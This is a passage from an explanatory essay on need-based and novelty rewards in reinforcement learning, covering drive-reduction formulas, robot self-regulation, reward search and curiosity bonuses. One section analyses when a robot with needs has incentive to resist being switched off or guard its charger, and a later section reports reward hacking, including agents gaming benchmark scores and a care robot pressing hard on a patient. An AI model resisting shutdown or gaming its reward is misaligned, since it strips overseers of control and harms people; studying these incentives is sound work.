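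One suggested remedy is to let agents keep learning in new conditions. Yoshida (2025) instead explores giving the agent's network a memory, so that it might learn during training how to adjust its behaviour later without further changes to its connections. This might work because an agent that senses its internal state also has indirect information about its latest reward, which depends on that state. Yoshida tested the idea on a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs change, which is far simpler than controlling a four-legged body to find food.

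### One learner or several

All these agents combine their needs into one drive and learn from one reward. In 2023, Zachary Dulberg and colleagues compared this arrangement with an agent made of several learners, each responsible for a single need. Each learner receives a reward only when its own need falls, and the learners compete to choose the agent's next action. Yoshida and colleagues report in their review that the divided agent was more efficient in complex environments. The title of Dulberg's paper also states that having "multiple selves" helps agents explore and adapt to change.

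Giving each need its own learner could reduce the number of values to estimate. With three cells and four levels of hunger, the mouse in the corridor needed twelve value estimates. If it also has four levels of thirst, a single learner needs 48 estimates, one for each combination of cell, hunger and thirst. A hunger learner and a thirst learner need twelve each, or 24 in all. With five such needs, a single learner needs 3,072 estimates, while five separate learners need 60 in all. If someone moves the water, only the thirst learner has to revise its estimates.

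A learner that senses only hunger can't account for the effect of thirst, which lowers the value of food in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. Combining the learners' estimates is also a problem. The hunger learner may value a path because food lies at the end of it, on the assumption that the agent will keep walking until it gets there. If the thirst learner takes over halfway, the agent never reaches the food. How serious this is depends on the rule for how the learners compete, which the designer also has to choose.

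### What vulnerability is supposed to add

Most of this work aims to explain animals or to build robots that look after themselves. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had a more ambitious aim when they proposed, in 2019, a class of robots that would regulate their internal states as living things do. The robots would have something like feelings, arising directly from those states, and would learn to cope with a wide range of situations that nobody had prepared them for.

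Man and Damasio think that a machine with a fragile body, and with sensors to monitor it, would have something at stake. Events would be good or bad for the machine itself, so it would have a reason to understand them. Animals are already in this position, because an animal that misjudges a predator or a berry may damage the body it needs for making its next judgement. A chess program has no such stake, because losing a game doesn't affect its ability to carry on, even though the result matters to the people watching.

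*Need is All You Need* describes a neural network that has a kind of need but no body. The network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. It regulates itself based on its own classifications, so a mistake can impair its ability to learn. According to the paper, networks of this kind adapt to concept shift, in which the correct label for an image changes over time.

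The experiment supports only the claim that a learner can benefit when its errors affect its own functioning. It doesn't show that anything matters to the network the way injury matters to an animal. The same doubt applies to robots. A phone is fragile, but nobody thinks it has a stake in not being dropped. Adding a damage sensor and a reward for low readings makes the phone act to avoid falls, but the designer could just as easily reward high readings. Those who think such a machine has a stake could reply that evolution fixed our own aversion to injury in a similarly arbitrary way, and we still have a stake in our bodies. A designer who only needs a careful robot doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, which behaviour alone can't settle.

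### What a robot could regulate

W. Grey Walter's robots of the mid-twentieth century looked for charging stations when they needed power. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* describes later need-driven systems, including one in which Sony's robot dog AIBO chose its behaviour to regulate its needs. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, such robots commonly ignore a need until it passes a threshold, then add its strength to that of any relevant stimulus. A robot following this rule would ignore its charger until its need for power passed the threshold, and would then be drawn to the charger more strongly if it was in view.

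Many of these needs are invented. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes a social robot called Mini that can be hungry, thirsty, bored or fatigued. Over 300 steps, its well-being score rose from 50 out of 100 to around 90 and mostly stayed there. It couldn't reach 100 because Mini could attend to only one deficit at a time while the others grew. But a robot has no use for water, and Mini's thirst is a number that software raises and lowers. The score therefore shows only that Mini managed the numbers its designers gave it.

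A robot that neglects its battery charge, motor temperature or wear eventually stops working. A walking robot carrying a heavy load can overheat within minutes. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore feed motor temperatures into a four-legged robot's learned controller and add reward terms that discourage overheating. Temperature in this design has an upper limit but no preferred level to return to. The simulated agent in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* is closer to an animal because it regulates its internal temperature by moving to suitable places, as a desert lizard does.

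Damage fits the drive formula less well. Its natural setpoint is zero, and most robots can't repair themselves, so for them damage can only produce a penalty. If a robot can get someone to repair it, the repair earns a reward, but the robot still has no reason to injure itself first, just as the mouse had no reason to get hungrier before eating.

Even when the variable is real, such as battery charge, its setpoint depends on what people want from the robot. An owner who wants the battery to last for years may prefer to keep it partly charged, while a rescue team would want it full at all times. Battery chemistry limits their choices, but it doesn't determine whether a long battery life matters more than being ready for an emergency.

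It is harder to find anything comparable in a language model, a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The computers that run it use power and get hot, but the model doesn't normally receive readings of either. Its connections usually don't change with use, so it doesn't wear out or tire. Its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, may be the nearest thing to a store that runs down. A long task fills the window, and software can give the model a measure of the space left. But starting a new session restores the whole window without harming the model. Thousands of copies may also be running at once with different amounts left, so it is unclear which "body" the level would belong to. A designer could still reward a model for keeping some context free, but this would be a budget for the task, much like Mini's thirst. The learning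 rate in *Need is All You Need* is a better parallel because it affects how the network works, but it has no role in a model that has stopped learning.

### Would such a machine resist being switched off?

One worry is that a machine with needs has a reason to protect itself, including from its owners. Self-protection is the purpose of Man and Damasio's design, so they can't dismiss this worry by denying that the machine would protect itself.

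We can work out how strong the reason is from the formula in the previous section. An agent's total discounted reward equals its present drive minus a fraction of all its later drives, so it can never gain more than its present drive by staying on. Suppose a robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and a drive that alternates between 1 just before a charge and 0 just after it. Before a charge, staying on is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53. After a charge, it is worth about −0.53, because the robot's drive rises next. If switching the robot off ends its rewards, being off is worth 0. The robot therefore has a slight reason to avoid being switched off when its battery is low and to switch itself off when the battery is full.

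By comparison, a robot that earns 10 units of praise at every step would lose 100 by being switched off, however much praise it had already received. On this measure, an unregulated reward gives a machine much more reason to stay on than a need does. A robot rewarded only for cleaning would also have to stay charged to clean, so leaving out needs doesn't remove its incentive to protect itself.

This answer depends on how the designer scores the end of a run. If being switched off counts as having an empty battery, which has a drive of 9, a fully charged robot loses 9 when it is switched off. If the robot is instead penalized for every step it spends in need, being off scores better than any future that contains some need. The two forms of reward lead to the same best policy only if the run can't end early. In the diet simulation, the run ended when a nutrient passed its fatal limit, with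 no separate penalty for dying. The animals still had a reason to avoid starvation, because their drive rose all the way to the limit. Drive doesn't rise like this before an agent is switched off, so learning not to starve doesn't teach the agent to avoid being switched off.

The worry is more serious when it concerns resources. Unplugging a robot's charger does raise its drive, and a robot that can predict this has a reason to prevent it. In *planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents began to plan ahead when resources were scarce. Such planning is useful in a robot that works alone on a hillside, but in an office it could lead the robot to guard the only socket. The numbers above are small, but even a small incentive is enough to determine an action if no other part of the reward opposes it.

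### Whether needs make a machine useful

A robot can keep its battery full and its motors cool without doing anything for anyone. The diet study opens with a household robot that has to balance charging, temperature control, housework and the replacement of parts. Only housework concerns the house rather than the robot itself, and no sensor inside the robot can measure whether the owner is satisfied with the kitchen floor.

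The designer also decides what a robot does once its needs are met. The simulated robot of Jimenez Rodriguez (2023) explores when full and, when hungry, goes to food it has learned about. An agent rewarded only for reducing drive has no need to explore when full, unless exploring helps it meet later needs. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, a preprint, claims that bodily needs alone can lead an agent to keep acquiring new skills. Even if this is right, the skills would be for surviving in the agent's environment and may have little to do with what an owner wants done.

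One reply is to make the robot work to meet its needs, for instance by letting it charge only after it has cleaned a room. *Need is All You Need* similarly ties a network's functioning to how well it classifies digits. But a robot that must clean to charge has no reason to clean once it is fully charged, or at all if it finds another socket. Another reply is to make other people's needs part of the robot's own drive, as *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) does for pairs of simulated agents. This helps only with needs the robot can sense. Laurencon and colleagues list the desire for recognition among the motives that are hard to express in their framework, because it has no direct relationship with the body.

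Qian and colleagues' approach is more practical. Their robot learns to walk because the designers reward walking, and its temperature affects only how it walks. A household robot could similarly have one reward for housework and others for looking after itself. The designer would then have to decide how large a rise in motor temperature a clean floor justifies. The robot can measure its motor temperature, but the value of a clean floor has to come from another source.

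## What a reward lacks when no need stands behind it

A regulated variable such as hunger supplies a sensor, a scale, a stopping point and a standard for judging whether the reward is wrong. A designer could reward a household robot for its owner's praise in the hope of getting clean floors, but praise does not come with any of these.

| | Hunger | Approval | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A reading of the energy stores | Whatever the designer picks: smiles, words, ratings | The agent's own record of what it has met |
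| Scale | The size of the shortage | None | None |
| Stopping point | The setpoint | None | Each new thing wears off, but there is always another |
| Standard of error | The stores fail to rise after a meal | None inside the agent | None that shows whether the new thing was worth seeing |

An agent can detect novelty more easily than social approval, because it can keep track of where it has been but has to infer whether someone else approves.

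A reward with no need behind it also lacks a standard of error. A sensor for food can mislead, but the body's later state can reveal the mistake. In the salt simulations by Duriez and colleagues, an agent that overrated a salty drink corrected itself because its sodium level failed to rise. A robot rewarded for smiles may likewise discover that some were only polite, for example when its owner sells it. But that discovery can't change the reward unless the designer has specified that a smile is an estimate of the owner's real opinion and has supplied a later measure of that opinion. The robot might also read its owner perfectly and still value her good opinion at 10 when 1 would be better. No later measure could correct that value, because it isn't an estimate of anything.

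An agent's record of novelty has the same weakness, because it can't show that a room wasn't worth entering. Even a perfect memory would only correct errors about whether the agent had entered the room before.

Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and in 2014 they listed social and novelty rewards as "a key challenge for the future". But a formula in the same paper shows fairly precisely what goes wrong when a reward has no such system behind it.

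### A bonus that ignores the body

The formula comes from their attempt to explain overeating. Foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt seem to go on stimulating the brain's reward system after the body has had enough, so Keramati and Gutkin added a constant, T, to the drive-reduction reward:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

T is positive for very palatable food and zero for ordinary food. In the simulation, deprived agents given only ordinary food settled at the setpoint. Agents given only palatable food with the same energy content ate more and settled above the setpoint, and agents given both preferred the palatable food.

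Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, each mouthful raises the energy level by K = 1, and the bonus T for each mouthful is 9. An agent already at its setpoint earns 0 − 1 + 9 = 8 for one more mouthful. The next three earn 6, 4 and 2. The fifth would take the agent from 4 units above the setpoint to 5 and earn 0, so an agent that looks one step ahead stops eating at 4 units above. Keramati and Gutkin show that with this drive the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), here 4.5, so the agent behaves as though it were 4.5 units hungrier than it is.

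The agent still stops eating, because every mouthful carries some energy and the penalty for overshooting the setpoint keeps growing. But it overshoots further when the food is less nourishing. It stops 9 units above the setpoint if each mouthful supplies half a unit of energy, and 45 units above if each supplies a tenth of a unit.

Praise supplies no energy, so K = 0. The two drive terms then cancel, leaving a reward of T, and the formula for the shifted setpoint divides by zero. The agent collects a reward of 9 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, this stream is worth 900, whereas eliminating a food deficit of 10, which has a drive of 100, can never be worth more than 100.

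The agent still eats when its deficit is large enough. Suppose it can either eat a unit of ordinary food or receive a unit of praise at each step. From a deficit of 10, the first unit of food earns 19, more than the 9 it would get from praise, so it eats. Each further unit earns less, and at a deficit of 5 the next one earns only 9. The agent then has no reason to keep eating, so it goes back to seeking praise with half its deficit left. If praise were worth 20, it wouldn't start eating until its deficit reached 11. As the deficit grows, eating eventually earns more than any fixed bonus. But the larger the bonus the designer chose, the larger the deficit the agent must survive before it eats.

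A bonus with no need behind it also removes a safeguard against repetition. Under drive reduction, any series of actions that returns the body to its starting state earns no net reward, apart from the effect of discounting. The agent earns the bonus again each time it repeats the series, much as a football-playing agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly. A designer can cap or shrink the bonus, but needs some basis for choosing the cap. The natural place to look for one is in what approval and novelty lead to.

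### Approval as a sign of food

Approval may be valuable only because of what tends to follow it. Parents look after a child who pleases them, and people help a colleague they like. Approval would then be a secondary reinforcer in Hull's sense, and the value function provides a mechanism for secondary reinforcement. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) notes that once an agent has learned which events predict reward, those events act as rewards themselves.

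Suppose the mouse in the corridor hears "well done" one step before it reaches cheese with a reward of 10. The sound itself has a reward of 0. If the mouse moves its estimate for the moment after the sound halfway toward 10 each time, the estimate rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and the mouse will soon work to hear the sound. Keramati and Gutkin count this as an advantage over Hull's original theory, which they think could not explain how money, or a light that signals food, comes to motivate behavior when it reduces no drive itself.

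A liking of this kind should fade in two ways. If the cheese stops coming, the estimate falls by half with each "well done" that brings no cheese, and the mouse unlearns the connection. If the mouse is full, the connection survives, but the cheese it predicts is worth nothing for now. Both happened in the key-pecking simulation described earlier. Agents gave up the green key because they no longer expected water from it, and the yellow key because they were no longer thirsty. One could tell the two apart by making the agents thirsty again and seeing which key they went back to.

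If an agent values approval because it predicts food, approval gains what it lacked as a reward with no need behind it. Its scale is the worth of the food it predicts, it loses its appeal when the agent is full, and it can be wrong, because the food may not arrive. It is hard to know whether real approval works like this. People don't seem to tire of approval after eating, which looks like evidence against it, but approval also predicts many things other than food. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) cites an early conditioning experiment in which a cue paired with both food and water was worth more to animals than a cue paired with only one. A cue paired with food, warmth, protection and help should lose its appeal only when all those needs are met at once, which hardly ever happens. People's desire for approval could therefore look insatiable even if it came entirely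 from the other rewards that approval predicts.

Better evidence would come from an animal for which approval had never predicted anything. Similar evidence exists for exploration and play, where Singh and colleagues point to a wide body of data showing that the behaviour doesn't depend on earlier pairing with a biological need. It also exists for contact, since Harlow's infant monkeys preferred the cloth mother whether or not she fed them. The equivalent for approval is hard to imagine, because nobody could raise a child whose parents treated it the same whether or not they approved of it.

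A designer can build secondary approval without settling this. The robot needs no reward term for approval, only an owner who reliably lets it charge after praising it. But it will value her praise only as far as the praise leads to charging, and if it finds a socket it can use without her, it should lose interest in her. It also has no reason to prefer sincere praise to insincere praise that leads to charging just as well. A designer who wants approval to count for its own sake will have to base its value on something other than charging.

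### Goals as setpoints

In 2019 Juechems and Summerfield proposed that people can acquire new setpoints. A video game can pass its points directly to a learning program, but an animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out their value. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people do this partly by measuring progress towards goals. Alongside setpoints for hunger and thirst, a person has a desired level of savings, professional status or moral worth. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the person's distance from all these levels, calculated with the same kind of formula that Keramati and Gutkin use. A person who does nothing can also move further from these levels, as happens with energy, because an unpaid credit card debt, for example, keeps growing.

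If they are right, approval may be a regulated reward in people. Someone who wants her colleagues' respect has a level in mind, a sense of her current level and a gap to close.

Juechems and Summerfield concede that money is a hard case for the theory, because getting rich doesn't always dull the wish to get richer. In reply, they cite a study of taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful and they could have earned more by staying. They also point out that people divide their money in advance among different purposes, and tend to squander a surplus in one budget rather than move it to another. Both habits make more sense if people are trying to meet a separate target for each purpose than if they are simply maximising income. But the taxi drivers may have stopped early because busy shifts are tiring.

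Juechems and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a virtual zoo. At each step, participants chose between an offer of lions and one of elephants, and their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal was scarce. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about the money would also have favoured the scarcer animal. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge the related limitation that lions and elephants were both converted into cash.

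An engineer can copy the scheme by giving a robot a target of ten compliments a day and setting its drive to the square of its distance from that target. The first compliment then earns a reward of 19, the tenth earns 1 and the eleventh earns −1, so the robot stops seeking them after ten. But the designer made up that stopping point, and nothing in the machine goes wrong at five compliments or at fifty. The designer also has to decide how many compliments equal one unit of battery charge.

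Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that they can't say people choose goals for the reward they will bring, because on their theory the goals determine the reward. One possible answer is that people adopt complex goals as means to simpler ones, and those as means to satisfying bodily needs. This is plausible for a goal like becoming a lawyer, but it makes approval a secondary reward again, reached by planning instead of by repeated pairing. Another possible answer is that friends and advertisers suggest goals to us. Juechems and Summerfield write that "we do not know how goals are computed", and suspect that the process is at least partly arbitrary.

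Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, treat choosing a goal like any other choice, in which a person estimates what each option is worth. She can do so from experience, by predicting the consequences, or from social cues, such as seeing other people pursue the same goal. Social cues might be a source of value that doesn't come from the body, but people don't copy everyone's goals equally. If a student copies a teacher because she admires him, his opinion must already matter to her, and the theory was supposed to explain why it does. Molinaro and Collins admit that their account can become somewhat circular, and suggest that the same circularity might explain habits and addiction.

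The review contains good evidence that goals shape rewards once people have them. People can immediately treat a neutral, unfamiliar outcome as a reward, and learn from it, if it fits their current goal. After a marathon, runners' satisfaction depends on the time they were aiming for. So the proposal seems right about how a goal creates reward, but it doesn't explain where the goal came from.

A designer who sets a target must also decide whether it should change. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave simulated agents a reward that depended on prior expectations and comparisons as well as on the task. These agents learned faster but were less happy, so there may be a good reason for standards to rise with success. But if the robot's target rises with every day's compliments, the robot again has no point at which to stop seeking them.

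### Searching for the reward that works best

Singh and colleagues ask which reward function would lead an agent to do well by an outside measure, which they call fitness. This avoids the question of what approval or novelty is worth to the agent. Fitness corresponds to reproductive success in animals, and the designer can choose it for a machine. The agent learns from the reward and has no access to the fitness score.

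Given an agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many such histories. Finding r* is simple in principle. A designer lets an agent live and learn with one reward function in many environments, adds up the fitness, and then does the same for every other candidate.

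Singh and colleagues ran their first experiment on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between environments. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and fitness rose by one for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

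Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry worked very badly over lives of 75,000 steps, although it is the obvious choice because it matches the measure of fitness. Even with a penalty for hunger added, such rewards did worse than many that also took account of thirst. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1 for not being hungry. Thirst therefore lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, and only a narrow range around that figure worked well. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agents drank far more often and ate too little.

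Each agent could in principle have learned during its life that drinking makes eating possible, and so come to value water as a secondary reinforcer. Because a liking for water was built into the reward, the agent had to learn only where the water was, which changed between environments. The 0.04 comes from comparing whole lives, though it looks as arbitrary as any number a designer might type in.

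In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes. When an agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half open for one step, during which the agent could eat, and then the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step and then contained food again. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness.

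The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore briefly reduced the penalty, whether or not there was anything inside. Agents with this reward spent their early lives, before any food appeared, learning to open boxes, and when the food appeared they began eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best reward based on hunger alone had to start learning at that point.

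The agents' liking for boxes is rather like the monkeys' willingness to work at puzzles without a reward. It can't have been secondary, that is, learned by pairing boxes with food, because for half the agents' lives there was no food. Singh and colleagues think evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding in the same way, because these behaviors contributed to reproduction over many generations. The experiment shows how this could have happened, but it doesn't show that it did.

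An agent can do better at one thing when it is rewarded for something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limitations. They conjecture that an agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn could be given the designer's goal as its reward, and that other rewards help only by compensating for an agent's limitations.

One of their tests bears directly on novelty. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could detect only when standing on it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The candidate rewards combined a component for eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current location. Repeating an action immediately earned no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earned nine-tenths of the maximum.

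| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best mixture of eating and recency bonus | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 0.1153 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird did much worse than if it had moved at random. The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the recency bonus a weight of 0.989. Although the designers cared only about worms, the search weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as food. The table at the start of the section lacked this relative weight.

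The right reward for novelty depends on the learner as well as the world. In a companion test, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The novelty bonus helped at intermediate planning depths and made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach the worm from anywhere. A designer who improves a robot's planning should therefore expect the old weight on novelty to be wrong.

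Exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to agents whose rewards depend on food, expectations and comparisons, with and without simulated pain. The paper tests 312,130 reward functions in each of two settings and runs 300 lives for each function, or more than 93 million lives per setting. That is feasible in a tiny simulated world, but not for a robot that takes hours to train.

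### Language models that write rewards

Engineers now often have a language model propose candidate rewards, so they need to test only a few. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) defines the task almost exactly as Singh and colleagues did, as a search for the reward that produces the agent with the highest score on a separate fitness function. The fitness function may come from a human operator or an automatic procedure.

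*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces these methods back to the 2009 paper and compares six of them. In a typical method, the language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one, scores the results, and gives the model feedback to revise the best candidate. In one run, a method called Eureka generated eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The arm succeeded 89% of the time when trained on the best reward and never when trained on the worst.

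Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. According to the paper, this is because most of these programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, the language model quickly suggests what to reward, and much of the remaining effort goes into finding how heavily to weight each term.

The fitness measure has a more serious problem. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and judged whether each had done its task and whether it had done so naturally. For a robot arm handling objects, their judgements of success correlated fairly well with the benchmark's scores (0.78), but for human-shaped robots the correlation was only 0.26. Of 67 trained agents in the walking and crawling tasks, 9 scored above 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching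 a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study was very small, with only two raters, both co-authors of the paper. But the weakness in the walking and crawling scores doesn't depend on their judgment. The researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these reached comparable scores. A search for the best reward will find whatever the fitness measure scores highly, so the designer has to get that measure right instead of the reward.

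The same kind of search could set the size of a reward for praise. One could train many simulated robots, each with a different reward for praise, and keep the value with which they learned the most housework. That value would depend on how the simulated owners gave praise. If they praised only good work, the search might well produce a high reward, and a robot with that reward could do badly in a home where the owner praises everything. Somebody would also have to score the housework. If a person did this by watching the robot and saying whether she was satisfied, the measure of fitness would itself be a form of approval.

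## Novelty rewards computed from the agent's own learning

The simulated bird that searched for worms could measure novelty by noting when it had last taken each action in each place. A robot with a camera can't do this, because it hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. Designers therefore usually compute novelty from something the agent is learning, such as a model of what it will see next, and reward the agent where that model is poor or improving. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form of the total reward:

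r = e + βi

Here e is the task reward (such as points in a game), i is the novelty bonus, and β is the weight of the bonus. The methods differ in how they compute i.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has been in a state:

i = 1/√N

If β is 1, a mouse earns 1 on its first visit to a cell, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. β is divided by √N because, when the food in a cell varies from visit to visit, the error in the mouse's estimate of the average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the mouse knows least about the food. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) notes that most theoretical results on exploration rely on this quantity. A count bonus thus has a natural scale, provided that its purpose is to find other rewards.

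The bonus never reaches zero, and without discounting its total grows without limit, to about 19 after 100 visits and 199 after 10,000. But if the mouse can get crumbs worth 0.1 per step elsewhere, they are worth more than the bonus after about 100 visits to the cell.

Counting fails when states rarely repeat, because nearly every count is then zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a model that assigns a probability to each image. If the model gives an image a probability of ρ before seeing it and ρ′ just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

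N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose seeing a room once more raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then about 1.9, so the room is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tested its estimate, the pseudo-count, on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero the first time the chicken got across. It then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, though it was only a fraction of that number. The bonus helped most in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few points to collect. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms consistently.

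### Prediction error as curiosity

Another option is to have the agent predict what will follow its action and give it a bonus equal to the size of its error. As the agent learns about a place, the error shrinks and so does the bonus.

Predicting every pixel causes trouble. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent can never predict exactly and which make no difference to it. Their solution was to train a network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. To do this, the network needs to represent only things that the agent's actions affect. The bonus is then

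i = (η/2)‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ is the network's summary of the next image, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of that summary, and η is a scaling factor. Leaves should drop out of the summary, because they provide no clue to the agent's action.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard learner without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned the route quickly. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, while the standard learner and an agent that predicted pixels always failed. The plots average only three runs per method, so 66% presumably means two out of three. In another test, where white noise covered 40% of the agent's view, the agent that used the summary still got a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled.

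Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenes it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit that required a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses. When they continued training the agent on the third level, it did worse than before. It couldn't get past a hard section and had already learned to predict everything leading up to it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its skills decayed. They compare this to boredom.

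In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea in 54 environments without any outside reward. In 75% of the Atari games, curious agents that used Pathak's type of summary outscored agents acting at random. With more computing power, a curious Mario agent discovered 11 levels. In *Pong*, curious agents controlling both paddles kept the ball in play so long that the game's software malfunctioned.

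These results support novelty as a reward less strongly than they seem to because, as Burda and colleagues point out, people design games to lead players from one new thing to the next. Even so, curiosity-driven agents did worse than random play in some games. What is new and what is useful are probably less connected in an ordinary kitchen than in a Mario level.

### The noisy television

Suppose a mouse watches a television that shows static, and each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. A mouse rewarded for prediction error receives 0.25 at every step, however long it watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of rewards for watching forever is 25.

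Suppose a new room also starts with an error of 0.25, and each visit halves it. The mouse earns 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625, and can never earn more than 0.5 in total from the room. To maximize its reward, it should therefore stop exploring and watch television.

If the mouse is instead rewarded for the fall in its error, known as learning progress, the room yields 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, for a total of 0.25. The television yields nothing once the mouse has learned to predict 0.5. If the mouse began by predicting black for every pixel, its error would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.25, so it would earn a little reward for learning the average brightness of static and then no more.

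Burda and colleagues tested a version of this television in a nine-room maze with a reward at the far end. Without the television, agents with curiosity usually learned to reach the reward, while agents without curiosity never did. Adding the television and an action that switched it to a random channel drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the reward consistently after enough training. Pathak's summary offers little protection here because the agent causes the channel to change, so the network is likely to represent the change.

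The problem also arises by accident. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next scene kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not reliably predict which room it would be in next, and it kept earning reward for its errors.

### Random network distillation

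In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues, who described the doorway problem, proposed a bonus meant to avoid it. They distinguish four causes of prediction error, of which only the first is a reason to explore: too little experience, randomness in what the agent is predicting, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model.

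Their method gives the agent a prediction problem that has no randomness. They take a neural network, give it random connections and never change it. This network f turns each image x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent meets, and the bonus is its error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but each image always produces the same ones. The second network's error is low on images like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it works as a measure of novelty.

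In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus and 400 for one rewarded for errors in predicting the next scene. The average human score was 4,753. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In *Pitfall!*, another game with few points to collect, none of the three agents found a positive reward.

Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull and moving in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A household robot with the same novelty bonus might drop plates because it has rarely seen one fall.

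The agent also struggled with plans whose rewards came much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for two doors at the end. The bonus for what might lie behind the last doors was too small to outweigh the points for opening an easy door now.

Static remains a partial problem because, although each frame has a fixed target, the second network has to learn the targets for an enormous number of possible frames. The bonus can also be inconsistent between states. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct this by drawing the targets from a probability distribution.

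### Information gain and learning progress

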